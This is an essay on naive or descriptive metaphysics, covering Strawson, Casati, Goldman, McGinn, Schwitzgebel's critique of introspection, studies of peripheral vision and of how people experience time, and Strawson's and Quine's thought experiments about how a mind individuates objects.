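# Introspection and thought experiments as evidence for the naive metaphysics of non-human minds

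## What is a mind's naive metaphysics, and how could anyone find it out?

A mind's naive metaphysics, or naive ontology, is the set of basic kinds of things that the mind takes the world to contain in perception and unreflective thought. For an adult human, these seem to include objects such as pebbles and tables, parts of objects, events such as a fall or a handshake, places, and features such as colours. "Naive" means prior to theory. A physicist may say that a table is mostly empty space, and a philosopher may argue that strictly speaking there are no tables, but both still see a table and put their cups on it.

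Philosophers have mostly described humans' naive metaphysics by reflecting on their own experience and on what people would say. Over the past few decades, some have also used results from experimental psychology. It is much less clear whether any of these methods can reveal the naive metaphysics of a mind that humans cannot examine by introspection, such as a chimpanzee's or a newborn baby's.

### Strawson's project

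The usual name for the study of naive metaphysics is "descriptive metaphysics", which the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson introduced in *Individuals* (1959). Descriptive metaphysics, he wrote, "is content to describe the actual structure of our thought about the world", while revisionary metaphysics tries to produce a better structure. He classed Aristotle and Kant as descriptive metaphysicians, and Leibniz and Berkeley as revisionary ones.

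Strawson expected one description of our basic concepts to fit everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* quotes his claim that there is "a massive central core of human thinking which has no history", made up of concepts that the plainest and the most sophisticated thinkers share. On the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he held that our thought is basically about fairly long-lasting, perceptible bodies that we can recognise as the same again. To judge that this tree is the one she passed yesterday, a walker needs a stable frame of reference, and Strawson argued that only objects provide one. In its comparison of objects with events, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that a scheme containing only events would not be enough. One of his methods was to imagine creatures whose experience is quite unlike ours, in a world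 of sounds, and to work out how far they could think about objects.

In *Representational Advantages*, the philosopher Roberto Casati (2003) uses Strawson's term for a thorough description of the world as thought and perception present it, whether or not science agrees.

### Two tables, and what else is in the room

Suppose a room contains two wooden tables, a metre apart. Someone asked what is there will say "two tables". But if the tables exist, it is a small step to say that the left half of each exists too, along with the sum of the two tables (a single scattered object with both tables as parts) and the sum of the two left halves. If each table is symmetrical and weighs twenty kilograms, a left half weighs ten, the sum of the tables forty, and the sum of the left halves twenty, the same as one table. All of these are lumps of matter with a size, a shape and a location, not abstract objects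 like numbers.

Of these, only the tables are whole objects. According to Casati, a whole object is both self-connected and maximal. A thing is self-connected, or all in one piece, when any two of its parts can be joined by a path that never leaves the thing. It is maximal when it is not a proper part of another self-connected thing. An ant can walk between any two points on the first table without stepping off, and no larger piece of wood contains the table, so the table is a whole object. Its left half is also self-connected, but it is part of a larger piece, so it is not maximal. The sum of the two tables is not self-connected, because the ant would have to cross a metre of floor to get from one to the other. The sum of the left halves is not self-connected either.

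The floor raises a worry because the tables touch it. The answer, from a note in Casati's paper, is that maximality is always relative to some sensible property. For a table on a stone floor, the property of being a continuous stretch of wood will do.

These differences show up at the boundaries. A table's surface separates wood from air almost everywhere, whereas the boundary of its left half runs partly through the middle of the table top, where there is wood on both sides and no visible edge. The sum of the tables has two separate boundaries, although a whole object can also have two, as a ball with a sealed hollow inside does. Such differences matter to vision, and Casati thinks vision exploits them, but they hardly amount to a difference between real things and unreal ones.

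People nevertheless treat whole objects very differently from their parts and from sums of those parts. They seldom notice the left half of a table as a thing, and English has no everyday noun for the sum of two left halves. A noun that applies to a whole object often doesn't apply to its parts. Rips and Hespos (2015) point out that part of the wood in a chair is still wood, but part of the chair is not a chair.

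Flocks and handles are exceptions. A flock is scattered and a handle is an attached part, yet we have words for both, and people can easily see and follow them. Casati therefore makes a relative claim, that whole objects have a representational advantage. He means that a cognitive system selects them for representation more readily than other things, or favors them in some other way.

Philosophers disagree about whether half-tables and table-sums exist. Casati borrows Peter van Inwagen's contrast between the universalist, who holds that any things whatever make up a further thing, and the nihilist, who holds that only the smallest elements exist. Decock (2018), in *Cognitive Metaphysics*, quotes W. V. Quine accepting, as a universalist would, a physical object made up of a momentary stage of a silver dollar in his pocket and the Eiffel Tower through its third decade. The universalist has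 to explain why people overlook the sum of the tables, and the nihilist has to explain why they believe in tables at all. Both explanations are psychological, and both assume that we already know what people believe exists. Researchers can study those beliefs without first deciding whether the universalist or the nihilist is right.

### Favoured over what?

The claim that a mind favours whole objects is incomplete until we add what it favours them over. These alternatives are called the contrast class. So far the contrast class has been parts and scattered sums, but there are others. We could ask whether a mind favours tables over the wood they consist of, over events such as a table being knocked over, or over features at places, such as brown here, flat there and an edge between. A mind that represented only features at places, and no things that stay the same over time, would have a feature-based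 ontology. That ontology would not include tables, even if the mind's owner could move around them perfectly well.

The choice of contrast class changes what a finding shows. Casati collects several contrast classes from psychology. Paul Bloom asks which individuals people can easily learn names for, and contrasts whole objects with inconspicuous parts and arbitrary collections. Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke propose that a child who hears a new word first tests whether it could refer to a solid object, which contrasts objects with loose portions of matter. Brian Scholl, who studies attention, also contrasts objects with locations, surfaces and individual visual features. Evidence that infants prefer a table to half a table would be evidence about parts, but wouldn't show whether they prefer a table to a patch of brown.

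Some preferences have no metaphysical interest. A visual system might favour whatever lies in the centre of view, for example, without being sensitive to kinds of thing. Not everyone accepts that humans favour objects over other kinds of thing, either. The psychologist J. J. Gibson thought that the terrestrial environment is better described in terms of a medium, substances and the surfaces between them than in terms of bodies in space. On his account, the room with the tables is primarily air, wood and the surfaces where they meet.

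### Goldman's programme and McGinn's objection

The philosopher Alvin Goldman has argued since the late 1980s that metaphysicians should draw on cognitive science. *The Relationship between Metaphysics and Cognitive Science* (Biabanaki, 2020) describes the structure of his programme. Goldman keeps Strawson's descriptive task, which he treats as the study of folk ontology, and adds the prescriptive task of working out which commitments we ought to accept. For colour, the descriptive task is to say how people think of a thing's being red, and the prescriptive task is to say what being red amounts to in the world, if anything.

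Psychology matters to metaphysics because metaphysicians rely on intuitions, and intuitions are shaped by the mental systems that produce them. Zarebski's *On the Realism of Human and Machine Representational Constraints* illustrates this with Goldman's work on events. Boris pulls a trigger, fires a gun and kills Pierre. Some philosophers count one event here, because everything happens in the same place and time. Others count three, because one can fire a gun without killing anybody. Goldman suggests that the two intuitions come from two mental formats for representing events, and he concludes that metaphysicians should recognise two categories of event. Similarly, the feeling that the tables are real things and their sum is a philosopher's invention might come from the way vision groups connected surfaces. If so, a metaphysician would want to know that before basing an argument on that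 feeling.

Colin McGinn, a former student of Strawson's, argues in *Types of Metaphysics* that the whole idea rests on a confusion. He says thought is psychological, so a description of how we think is psychology or anthropology, and calling it metaphysics does not make it a theory of reality. He compares it to "descriptive physics", an imagined subject that would record what people believe about the physical world. Such a subject might be interesting, but nobody would call it a new kind of physics. On this view, "people take there to be two tables and no table-sum" is a fact about people, and the number of things in the room is a separate question.

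In *A Program for "Naturalizing" Metaphysics, with Application to the Ontology of Events* (2007), Goldman accepts that metaphysicians want to understand the world as it is independently of how we think of it, and he expects many of them to find the study of the mind wrong-headed for that reason. He answers that metaphysical inquiry starts from ordinary default judgements but may go on to reinterpret or abandon them. *Cognitive Science for the Revisionary Metaphysician* (2019), a chapter in the volume *Metaphysics and Cognitive Science* that Goldman edited with Brian McLaughlin, argues for abandoning one folk view. It presents evidence suggesting that ordinary people bring purposes into their judgements about when some things make up a further thing, and concludes that this view deserves debunking.

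Kit Fine also holds that one should begin with how the world presents itself, though on other grounds. In *Naive Metaphysics*, Fine (2017) uses "naive metaphysics" to mean something slightly different, the study of what things are like, setting aside whether they are real. Someone who wants to deny that persons or numbers are real has to explain away the appearances, so she must first know what the appearances are.

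None of this refutes McGinn on classification. Goldman's answer makes folk ontology only a starting point for metaphysics, not a branch of it, and Biabanaki concludes that cognitive science can contribute a lot to the study of our concepts but that its role in realist metaphysics remains doubtful. Decock's more defiant reply will persuade only those who already accept Quine's view that every filled region of space and time contains an object. On that view, "what is there?" becomes trivial, and "what do we believe there is?" is the only interesting question left.

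Losing the title matters very little, though, to anyone who wants to know about minds, because they are asking what a mind takes the world to contain.

McGinn's second claim, which does affect the inquiry, is that common sense commits us to bodies, persons, space and time without committing us to any theory of what these are. People believe in tables without having a settled view on whether a table is a mind-independent substance or a standing possibility of perception. So a description of naive metaphysics should say only which kinds of thing a mind recognises and which it doesn't. The example of the tables meets this standard, since counting two things in the room and not three requires no theory of matter.

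He also remarks that the descriptive project, whatever it should be called, is "perfectly empirical, verifiable, and even scientific", since one just finds out what people believe. Casati's paper gives reason to doubt that this is so easy, especially when some of the minds in question are not human.

### Whose metaphysics?

Strawson wrote of "our" thought. Stjernberg (2009), in *Strawsons Descriptive Metaphysics*, asks who "we" are as one of several problems for Strawson, and Stjernberg's answers are mostly discouraging. Strawson meant human beings in general, but nothing in the idea of a naive metaphysics confines it to humans or to whole persons.

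Casati calls the remaining cases "alien systems". An alien system is any cognitive system, however intelligent or familiar, that humans cannot access consciously from the first person. Examples include the minds of apes and infants, and also much of what goes on in an adult's own head, such as the early stages of vision, which run without her awareness.

The same question arises for all of them because all of them respond selectively to their surroundings. A chimpanzee let into the room will walk round the tables and perhaps climb on one. A baby will stare at them. The adult's visual system separates them from the floor before she thinks about them. In each case one can ask whether the system treats the room as containing two tables, as containing one scattered thing, or as being brown and flat at various places. Researchers already write as if such questions had answers. Decock notes that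 titles in the field include the phrases "infants' metaphysics" and "ape metaphysics". The hope of answering them is also old. Casati quotes a line from Charles Darwin's notebooks, that "he who understands the baboon would do more toward metaphysics than Locke".

The unconscious cases add a complication. Suppose, as Casati does, that a person's visual system divides the scene into objects while her motion system represents properties at places. She may then have two naive ontologies. Goldman suggested to Casati in conversation that she might instead have many-sided representations, with different parts of the mind using different sides. Either way, there may be no single answer to what even one human mind takes the world to contain.

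### Three kinds of evidence

There are three ways to look for an answer. The first is introspection, in which an observer judges their own current experience or thought from the first-person point of view, for example by looking at a table and reporting what seems to be there. The second is judgement about words, in which a philosopher describes a real or imagined case and asks what we would say about it or what a word would refer to. For example, the philosopher might ask whether we would say that someone who sawed a table down the middle had made two new things or had only separated two that were already there. When the purpose is to find out how a mind divides up the world, this is a semantically driven thought experiment. The third is the controlled experiment, in which a psychologist might measure whether subjects follow a whole shape on a screen more accurately than one end of it.

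Casati (2003) regards introspection and word use as unstable and uncontrolled evidence, since people are not very transparent to themselves and the same speaker may use a word differently on different occasions. Experiments on representational advantages are controlled and can extend to apes, infants and unconscious vision, but they show only that a system responds better to certain things, and he argues that a system could do this without representing those things as objects. An alien system's observed preference for tables over half-tables therefore does not show that its world contains tables. The system may have no ontology, or it may have one that we cannot make out and may mistake for our own. If the doubts about introspection and words also stand, Casati writes, descriptive metaphysics is left "in dire straits", and he lists three ways of carrying on. One can describe an alien system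 as if it had a certain ontology, without asserting that it represents the world that way. One can accept looser standards for phenomenology, the description of how things appear in experience. Or one can take the surface form of what people say at face value, so that someone who says there are two tables in the room is, for the purposes of naive metaphysics, right about what her world contains.

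## Can people read their ontology off their own experience?

A woman standing in the room with the two tables will say she sees two tables. If asked how things look to her, setting aside what she knows about furniture, she will probably still describe two separate solid things, each in one piece. If she is right about how things look to her, introspection has revealed part of her naive metaphysics.

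A person who tries to read her ontology off her experience can fail in two ways. She may misdescribe the experience. For example, she may say she sees two solid tables when only the one she is facing looks solid and the other is a brown blur at the edge of her view, which she describes as having the shape she knows it has. Or she may describe her experience perfectly, but it may fit two metaphysical descriptions equally well. The way a table looks to her may not settle whether she sees it as something that has a colour and a shape, or as nothing more than the colour and shape occurring together.

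Casati means misdescription when he writes that phenomenology "can deliver illusory contents". He gives no examples, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives several.

### Schwitzgebel's case against introspection

Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make large and lasting mistakes about their own current experience, even when they are calm and attentive and have plenty of time. Many philosophers and psychologists doubt that people know why they chose a particular pair of socks. Schwitzgebel doubts that people even know what their visual experience is like as they look at the socks, which far fewer question. He thinks we do introspection badly but still need it.

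Schwitzgebel begins with emotion. He asks whether joy always feels the same or is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the gut, and whether anger is anything more than the feeling of bodily arousal. People who have often been joyful and angry still can't answer as confidently as they could say how many wheels a car has. Schwitzgebel admits that his wife reads his face better than he introspects. When she says he seems angry about doing the dishes again, he looks inward and finds no anger, but he is usually wrong.

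His visual example matters more for naive metaphysics. Most people he asks say that perhaps a square foot of their desk looks clear to them at any one moment. But human eyes pick up fine detail only within a degree or two of the point they are looking at, an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. In a test suggested by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, you look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from one side. The card has to come almost to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen.

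The card test shows a limit on eyesight, but experience could be richer than eyesight if the brain fills in what the eyes miss. Schwitzgebel therefore asks people to let their eyes move normally over a book cover while they attend to how clear the parts they aren't looking at seem. Most who try this decide that clarity falls off within a few degrees of the centre, and that they were wrong before. He suspects that they had first looked at the stapler, the pen and the wood grain in turn, found each one clear, and concluded that all of them were clear at once.

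His argument holds even if the second opinion is wrong. If visual experience is clear all over, he and the people who changed their minds are mistaken now. Either way, careful people reflecting in good conditions have made a large mistake about how much of the scene looks clear to them.

Even experts disagree about the experience of thinking. At a 2002 summer seminar in Santa Cruz, professional philosophers of mind spent most of a week discussing whether thought has an experiential character of its own, beyond images, inner speech and feelings. In a poll at the end, seventeen said it does and eight said it doesn't. Schwitzgebel remembers only two who said they didn't know, himself and Maja Spener.

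Perhaps everyone at the seminar was right, and people's experiences differ as much as their reports do. Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe of people whose bodies and behaviour are so alike. He says that feet vary too, but share a common design. Or perhaps introspecting changes the experience, so that someone who looks for a wide area of clarity briefly has one. Introspection would then tell us little about unexamined experience, which is what the study of naive metaphysics is about.

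A better reply is that introspection has a proper range and that Schwitzgebel has judged it by cases outside that range, which is like calling a stock-price program unreliable because it doesn't report the weather. He grants that people are seldom badly wrong about the colour of a bright object directly in front of them, or about a vivid pain. But he thinks it is arbitrary to count those reports as introspective and not reports about the clarity of the whole visual field, since people make both confidently and, as far as anyone can tell, in the same way.

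As Smithies points out in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, Schwitzgebel's case against the reliability of introspection rests on examples, not general principles. The more closely a new question resembles his examples, the better the case applies to it, and none of them is about whether the world looks as if it contains objects.

### Colour at the edge of vision

Schwitzgebel's evidence about vision comes mostly from conversations. *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (Cohen, Botch and Robertson, 2020) reports a controlled test of the related belief that we see colour out to the edges of our view.

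In one study, 160 people wore virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes while they looked around 360-degree films of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street dance. Their only task was to explore. Each person watched five twenty-second scenes, and the first four stayed in full colour. Seven seconds into the fifth, the software began draining the colour from the outer part of the view. This took five seconds, and the outer part stayed grey for the remaining eight. The coloured region followed the person's gaze, so people saw colour wherever they looked.

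The researchers gave four groups of forty people coloured regions of different sizes. When the colour ended 10 degrees from the point of gaze, leaving less than 5% of the visual field in colour, 30% of people failed to notice. At 17.5 degrees 50% failed to notice, at 25 degrees 65%, and at 32.5 degrees 83%. The researchers counted people as unaware only if they answered no to a series of increasingly pointed questions, the last of them about the colours, and still said they hadn't noticed after going back into the scene and seeing the effect. Everyone could see the grey easily once they knew about it, so the limits of the retina don't explain why they had missed it.

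In a second experiment, twenty people who already knew about the effect watched for it and pressed a button when the colour disappeared. Even they could not reliably detect the loss when it began more than about 37.5 degrees from the point of gaze.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that our sense of a richly coloured visual world is largely incorrect. They concede that their design can't rule out that some people saw the grey and forgot it before they were questioned. But they would be surprised if anyone forgot such a striking change so quickly.

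The argument has another gap, because participants who were wrong about the display may still have been right about their experience. If their visual systems supplied colour to the outer part of the scene, that part did look coloured to them, and anyone who said so was describing her experience correctly.

Some recent evidence makes this more plausible. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, argue that overconfidence cannot fully explain why the edges of vision seem so detailed. In one experiment, people judged the tilt of a striped patch either at the centre of view or 30 degrees away. The researchers adjusted the contrast so that people did equally well in both places, but people still trusted their central judgements more. They trusted peripheral vision more when the task was to tell a beach from a forest, which peripheral vision does well.

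Beatson and colleagues also discuss the uniformity illusion, in which people who stare at the middle of a display often come to see the central pattern everywhere, although the surrounding pattern is different. In a 2026 experiment, Otten and colleagues waited for the illusion to set in and then changed the centre to match the surroundings, so that the display really was uniform. Many people still saw the original central pattern in the surroundings, which is hard to explain as careless reporting.

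It is less clear whether memory supplies the missing colour. In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) had twelve people study five scenes and then turn their heads towards a view that was grey except in the middle. Two of the six people who had just seen the neighbouring part of the scene noticed the missing colour, compared with none of the six who had just seen a plain grey image. That is a difference of only two people. And if memory simply filled in the colour, a reminder of the scene should have made the loss harder to notice. The researchers suggest that memory also shapes what people expect to see, and so helps them notice when the scene is different.

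Casati remarks in a note that conscious peripheral vision seems to fade into unstable bundles of properties that are not objects and have no definite location. If he is right, the woman in the room may have an ontology of objects in the middle of her view and an ontology of features at the edges. But his remark is itself an introspective report, and Casati himself distrusts introspection. It also concerns a part of experience that people describe badly. If someone can't say how much of her view is clear, there is little reason to trust her report of whether its edges contain objects.

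### Checking introspection against tasks

The philosophers Tim Bayne and Maja Spener resist the general pessimism about introspection, holding that it is reliable for some questions and unreliable for others. Spener proposes to sort these questions by calibration, comparing introspection with tasks that people could do well only if their introspective judgements were accurate.

Early experimental psychologists raised worries about introspection as a way of collecting data more than a century ago, and *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception* (2021) criticizes today's philosophers of perception for not acknowledging these worries. Schwitzgebel suspects that people are so confident about their experience because nobody ever corrects them. A calibration task would also provide that correction.

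Eye tests give some reason to trust people's judgements of sharpness at the centre of their view. The optician switches between two lenses and asks which one makes the letters look sharper. If patients often got this wrong, they would go home with the wrong glasses and be unable to read road signs, but most of them can. Daily life offers no similar check on people's opinions about how wide the clear area is, because hardly anything they do depends on those opinions.

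Some ontological questions look promising by this standard, such as whether a room looks as if it contains two things or one. People count tables, point at them and walk between them, and they would often go wrong if two tables looked to them like a single thing. But these tasks require people to see the tables, and may not require them to judge how the tables look. A toddler can walk round a table without introspecting, whereas the optician's patient has to attend to how the letters look, because she knows that the letters themselves have not changed. So a person's success at counting tables shows that her vision separates them, but it supports her introspective report only if the report draws on the same visual information as the counting.

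The woman's report may draw on her beliefs instead of her experience. Schwitzgebel suspects that people often work out what their experience is like from what they know about the world. He knows that his burrito contains cheese, so he says it tastes cheesy, without much idea of what that taste involves. If the woman in the room reasons in the same way, from "there are two tables" to "it looks as if there are two tables", her report is good evidence of what she believes and weaker evidence of how the room looks to her. The report is still useful, because her belief that there are two tables is part of her naive metaphysics. But it does not establish that her vision, apart from her beliefs, divides the room in the same way.

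### Experiences that fit more than one metaphysics

Benovsky (2013) argues in *From Experience to Metaphysics* that even if people described their experience without errors, their descriptions would not settle several disputes about what the world contains.

Benovsky's simplest case is an apple on a table. Call the top half of the apple together with the left half of the table "Bernard". Two philosophers may disagree about whether Bernard is an object, one saying that she sees it as well as she sees the apple and the other that she plainly doesn't. Benovsky, following Trenton Merricks, replies that looking cannot settle the disagreement. What we see depends on the light that reaches our eyes, and the two halves reflect the same light whether or not they make up a further thing. The same argument applies to the table. Tiny particles arranged in the shape of a table would look and feel just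 as a table does, so pointing at the table does not refute the nihilist.

Most people think that when a red, juicy apple turns brown and rotten, it is still the same apple. Some philosophers think there is instead a series of different things, or temporal parts. Benovsky explains the appeal of the ordinary view with experiments, described by the psychologist Brian Scholl, in which people watch shapes move about a screen. If a shape goes behind a barrier and one with a different colour and form comes out at the right moment, people see one thing that has changed. If it comes out late, they see two things. They see lasting objects even when they know that the screen is only lighting up one patch after another. We would therefore seem to see a lasting apple even in a world that contained only a succession of short-lived ones.

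The same reasoning applies to a dispute about properties. According to the bundle theory, a tomato is its redness, roundness and other properties occurring together. According to the substratum theory, there is also something that has those properties. Bundle theorists sometimes say that we only ever perceive properties. An opponent can answer that she sees a red thing and has never seen redness on its own. The tomato would send the same light to their eyes on either theory.

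In an earlier paper, *The bundle theory and the substratum theory* (2007), Benovsky argued that the two theories are equivalent. If they are, there is no difference for anyone to see. Morganti (2008) rejects the equivalence in *Are the Bundle Theory and the Substratum Theory Really Twin Brothers?* But even if the theories differ, the difference need not be visible.

Benovsky argues against using experience as evidence about reality, but his argument needs a further step before it threatens the study of naive metaphysics. Even if our experience would be the same whether or not there are tables, it does not follow that the experience is neutral about tables. In an example he takes from L. A. Paul, a dot on the left of a screen and a dot on the right appear in quick alternation, and people see a single dot moving back and forth. They could have the same experience if a dot really moved. Yet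 the experience is plainly one of movement, and it is an illusion when the dots are only blinking. In the same way, a person can have an experience of a single, solid, lasting table even if the nihilist is right about what exists. Benovsky himself describes our experience as one of apples and tables.

In naive metaphysics, we should therefore ask whether anything in the experience favours one description over the other. Our experience favours tables over scattered sums because only the tables stand out from their surroundings.

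It is hard to find anything that decides between bundles of properties and bearers of properties. Researchers commonly say that vision represents objects, but this leaves open which philosophical notion of an object is right. Calibration won't help either, because people would pick up, slice and count tomatoes in the same way whichever answer was correct. It seems better to apply McGinn's point about common sense and say that people's naive metaphysics includes tomatoes but no theory of what a tomato is. This does not make it a feature-based ontology, since even a bundle of properties can last and move about.

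### Does time seem to pass?

Philosophers also appeal to experience in arguments about time. On a dynamical theory, time really passes. For example, only the present may exist, or reality may grow as new events come into being. On a non-dynamical theory, all events are equally real, and some are simply earlier than others. *Exploring people's beliefs about the experience of time* (Shardlow, Lee and Hoerl, 2020) reports that philosophers typically think experience supports the view that time passes. Benovsky thinks experience supports neither side. He argues that we notice time passing only by noticing change, and that a series of static stages could give us the same impression of change, as the frames of a film do.

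Latham, Miller and Norton (2019), in *Is Our Naïve Theory of Time Dynamical?*, found that about 70% of the US residents they sampled had a theory of time closer to a dynamical one, as did about 70% of people whose theory came from everyday life rather than science.

Those results concern what people believe. In *An Empirical Investigation of Purported Passage Phenomenology* (2020), Latham, Miller and Norton ran two online experiments that asked US participants how time seems to them. Participants rated six statements about moving time, such as "I can feel time passing" and "It feels like time is whizzing towards me", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also rated a negative version of each statement, such as "I cannot feel time passing". The researchers reversed these scores, so that a high score always meant that time seemed to pass.

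| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 321 | 327 |
| Time seems to pass (positive wording) | 71.4% | 79.5% |
| Time seems to pass (negative wording) | 56.7% | 51.4% |
| Average score, positive wording (4 is neutral) | 4.74 | 4.99 |
| Average score, negative wording | 4.34 | 4.06 |

If people are simply consulting a clear experience, wording should make little difference to their answers, but here it made a large difference. In the first experiment, 72% agreed that they could feel time passing and 43.6% agreed that they could not, so at least 15% must have agreed with both. In the second, the correlation between people's scores on the positive and negative statements was −0.01, so their answers to one set did not predict their answers to the other.

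Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, probably explains part of this. Allowing for it, Latham and colleagues think that time seems to pass, in the way the statements describe, for between half and three quarters of people. They also suggest that the experience is ambiguous, and that people partly follow the wording when describing it. Schwitzgebel's work suggests instead that the experience is quite definite and people are bad at describing it, and the data fit both explanations. Several of the statements are also familiar metaphors, so someone who agrees that time feels like a moving river may only be accepting a figure of speech.

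The researchers also tested whether people's beliefs about time match how time seems to them. Participants read descriptions of a dynamical universe and a non-dynamical one, and chose the one more like ours. If people base their theory of time on their experience, those who most strongly felt time pass should have preferred the dynamical universe. In the first experiment, they were slightly more likely to prefer the non-dynamical one. In the second, how strongly people felt time pass was unrelated to which universe they chose.

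People's choices also depended on which dynamical universe the experiment offered. Among those who passed a comprehension check, 95 of 213 (45%) in one experiment chose a universe in which only the present exists, while 106 of 164 (65%) in the other chose a universe that grows. The share of people counted as believing that time passes therefore varies with the version of passage that researchers describe to them.

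A researcher who wants to know whether people's naive metaphysics includes the passage of time thus cannot substitute their answers about what they believe for their answers about what they experience, or the reverse. It is also hard to think of a task that would calibrate the reports about experience. Catching a train or boiling an egg requires judging how long things take, but people could do that equally well whether or not time seemed to them to flow.

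## What do thought experiments about words show about how a mind divides up the world?

The way a person talks about a table might tell her whether she sees one lasting thing or a series of short-lived ones, which she can't learn by looking hard at it. She says that this is the table she bought ten years ago, and that the room contains two tables, not eight legs and two tops. Other people can hear what she says, but they can't check what she finds by introspection. A philosopher can also vary the case, for example by asking how much she could still say if her language had no word for "same".

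### More cat

In *Individuals*, Strawson imagines a language with no way of talking about particular things. English already has some sentences like this, which Strawson calls feature-placing. "It is raining" and "There is gold here" report a feature and roughly where it is, without picking out a particular thing. Suppose a community speaks only in feature-placing sentences and talks about cats as we talk about rain. When a cat walks in, they say "cat here". When another joins it, they say "more cat". If the first cat leaves and comes back, they say "more cat" again, because they have no words for the difference between a new cat and a returning one.

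On Strawson's account, speakers start to talk about cats as things when they split "more cat" into "another cat" and "the same cat again". To do that, they must be able to tell one cat from another and to tell whether this cat is the one they met before. Psychologists study these abilities as object individuation.

Strawson wanted to show what talk about particular things depends on. We can refer to this cat or that one only because there are facts about where cat is to be found, and a feature-placing speaker could state those facts without referring to any cat. His example also suggests a way to study naive metaphysics. It is easier to find out whether a mind distinguishes another cat from the same cat again than to tell directly whether it has an ontology of things or of features.

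### A world of sounds

In his other case, Strawson asks whether a hearer who experiences only sounds could think of anything as existing independently of himself. Sounds have pitch, loudness and timbre, but Strawson holds that sounds alone would give the hearer no idea of space. If the hearer hears part of a tune, then silence, then a later part, we might ask whether the same performance continued unheard or a new one began partway through the tune. This question is no use to him, because there is nowhere the tune could have been while he was not hearing it.

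Strawson then adds a "master-sound", a continuous tone that slides up and down in pitch, like the whistle of a faulty radio. At one pitch the hearer also hears a tune. As the tone rises, that tune fades and another grows louder. When the tone sinks back, the first tune returns, but at a later point in the melody. The pitch of the master-sound works rather like a position in space, and the hearer has some reason to think that the tune carried on while he was "elsewhere".

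The example was meant to test whether a mind needs physical bodies to think of things as continuing to exist while unperceived. Strawson cautiously answers that it needs at least something analogous to space, which the master-sound might provide.

Cohnitz and Häggqvist, in *Thought Experiments in Current Metaphilosophical Debates*, distinguish imagined cases that illustrate a theory, puzzles that prompt an investigation, and counterexamples that refute a theory. They add that a case's role can change over time. The sound world starts as a puzzle, since it is unclear what to say about the returning tune. Adding the master-sound makes it a possible counterexample to the view that only someone acquainted with bodies can think of things as existing unperceived. Unlike a puzzle, which can be useful without an answer, a counterexample works only if the imagined case is possible and our judgement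 about it is correct.

In the sound world, the reader makes that judgement. Strawson works out what we would count as good grounds for saying that the hearer thinks of his tunes as lasting. Nobody has lived in that world, and Strawson does not report what the hearer says about the tunes. Both of his cases therefore clarify what it takes to have an ontology of things, but they cannot show that any particular mind has one. Showing that requires looking at how the mind's owner uses words, or would use them, which is the kind of evidence Casati distrusts.

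### What is wrong with going by people's words

Casati complains that the same speaker may use a word differently on different occasions and that the surface form of a sentence can mislead. He gives each complaint a sentence or two and tests neither.

The first complaint might apply to the woman in the room with the two tables. She pushes them together for a dinner and asks a guest to sit at the end of the table. After dinner she asks him to help her carry the tables back. If her words reveal her ontology, she thought the two tables made up a single object during dinner but not afterward. More probably, she uses "table" sometimes for a piece of furniture and sometimes for a place to eat, and her view of what the room contains hasn't changed.

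Casati illustrates the second complaint with the sentence "The present king of France does not exist." It has the same form as "The present king of Norway does not ski", which a speaker uses to refer to a man and deny that he skis. If the sentence about France is taken at face value, anyone who says it refers to a king and denies that he exists, and so seems to believe in a king who isn't there. Casati asks whether speakers mean this.

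Hardly anyone thinks so. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1905 that sentences about "the present king of France" do not refer to a king at all. On his analysis, this one denies that exactly one person is now king of France. But the reason for looking past the surface is that we are already sure the speaker doesn't believe in non-existent kings. We have used what we know of her ontology to interpret her sentence, when the plan was to use the sentence to discover her ontology. With kings this does no harm. It matters more when she says "There is a dent in the table" and we want to know whether her world contains dents as well as tables. (Natural language ontology is the study of what such sentences imply if we take their wording seriously.)

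### Gavagai

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine argued that even a complete record of what a person would say in every situation would not settle what her words apply to. This difficulty is deeper than Casati's complaints, which leave open the possibility that a careful enough study of her words would settle it.

Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a villager says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess, and checks it by saying "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting whether the villagers agree. They agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree when none is.

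But whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear still on its head. So is a rabbit stage, a brief slice of a rabbit's life. "Gavagai" might apply to any of these. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts and at its current stage.

The linguist can next ask about sameness and number. Suppose the linguist points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the villager says yes, "gavagai" seems not to apply to rabbit parts, since an ear is not a foot. If she also says yes when asked whether this gavagai is the same as the one that came this morning, the word seems not to apply to rabbit stages either.

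But the linguist can ask these questions only after translating the villagers' words for "same" and "is" and their numerals. He worked out those translations from the same sort of evidence, and he can change them. Suppose he decides that the word he translated as "is the same as" really means "belongs to the same rabbit as". The ear and the foot belong to the same rabbit, so the villager's answer is now correct even if "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts. A similar change would make the villager's answers consistent with "gavagai" applying to rabbit stages.

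| What "gavagai" applies to | "This is the same gavagai as that" | "Two gavagai came today" |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | This rabbit is that rabbit | Two rabbits came |
| Undetached rabbit parts | This part belongs to the same rabbit as that part | Parts belonging to two rabbits came |
| Rabbit stages | This stage belongs to the same rabbit's life as that stage | Stages from two rabbits' lives came |

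The three translations of each sentence are true in the same circumstances. Every ordinary rabbit part belongs to just one rabbit, so the linguist can convert any remark about rabbits into a remark about parts grouped by the rabbit they belong to. Further questions about sameness or number won't distinguish the translations, because he can adjust how he translates those questions too. Quine calls this the inscrutability of reference. He thinks there is no fact about which translation is right, not even one that the villagers know and the linguist can't find out.

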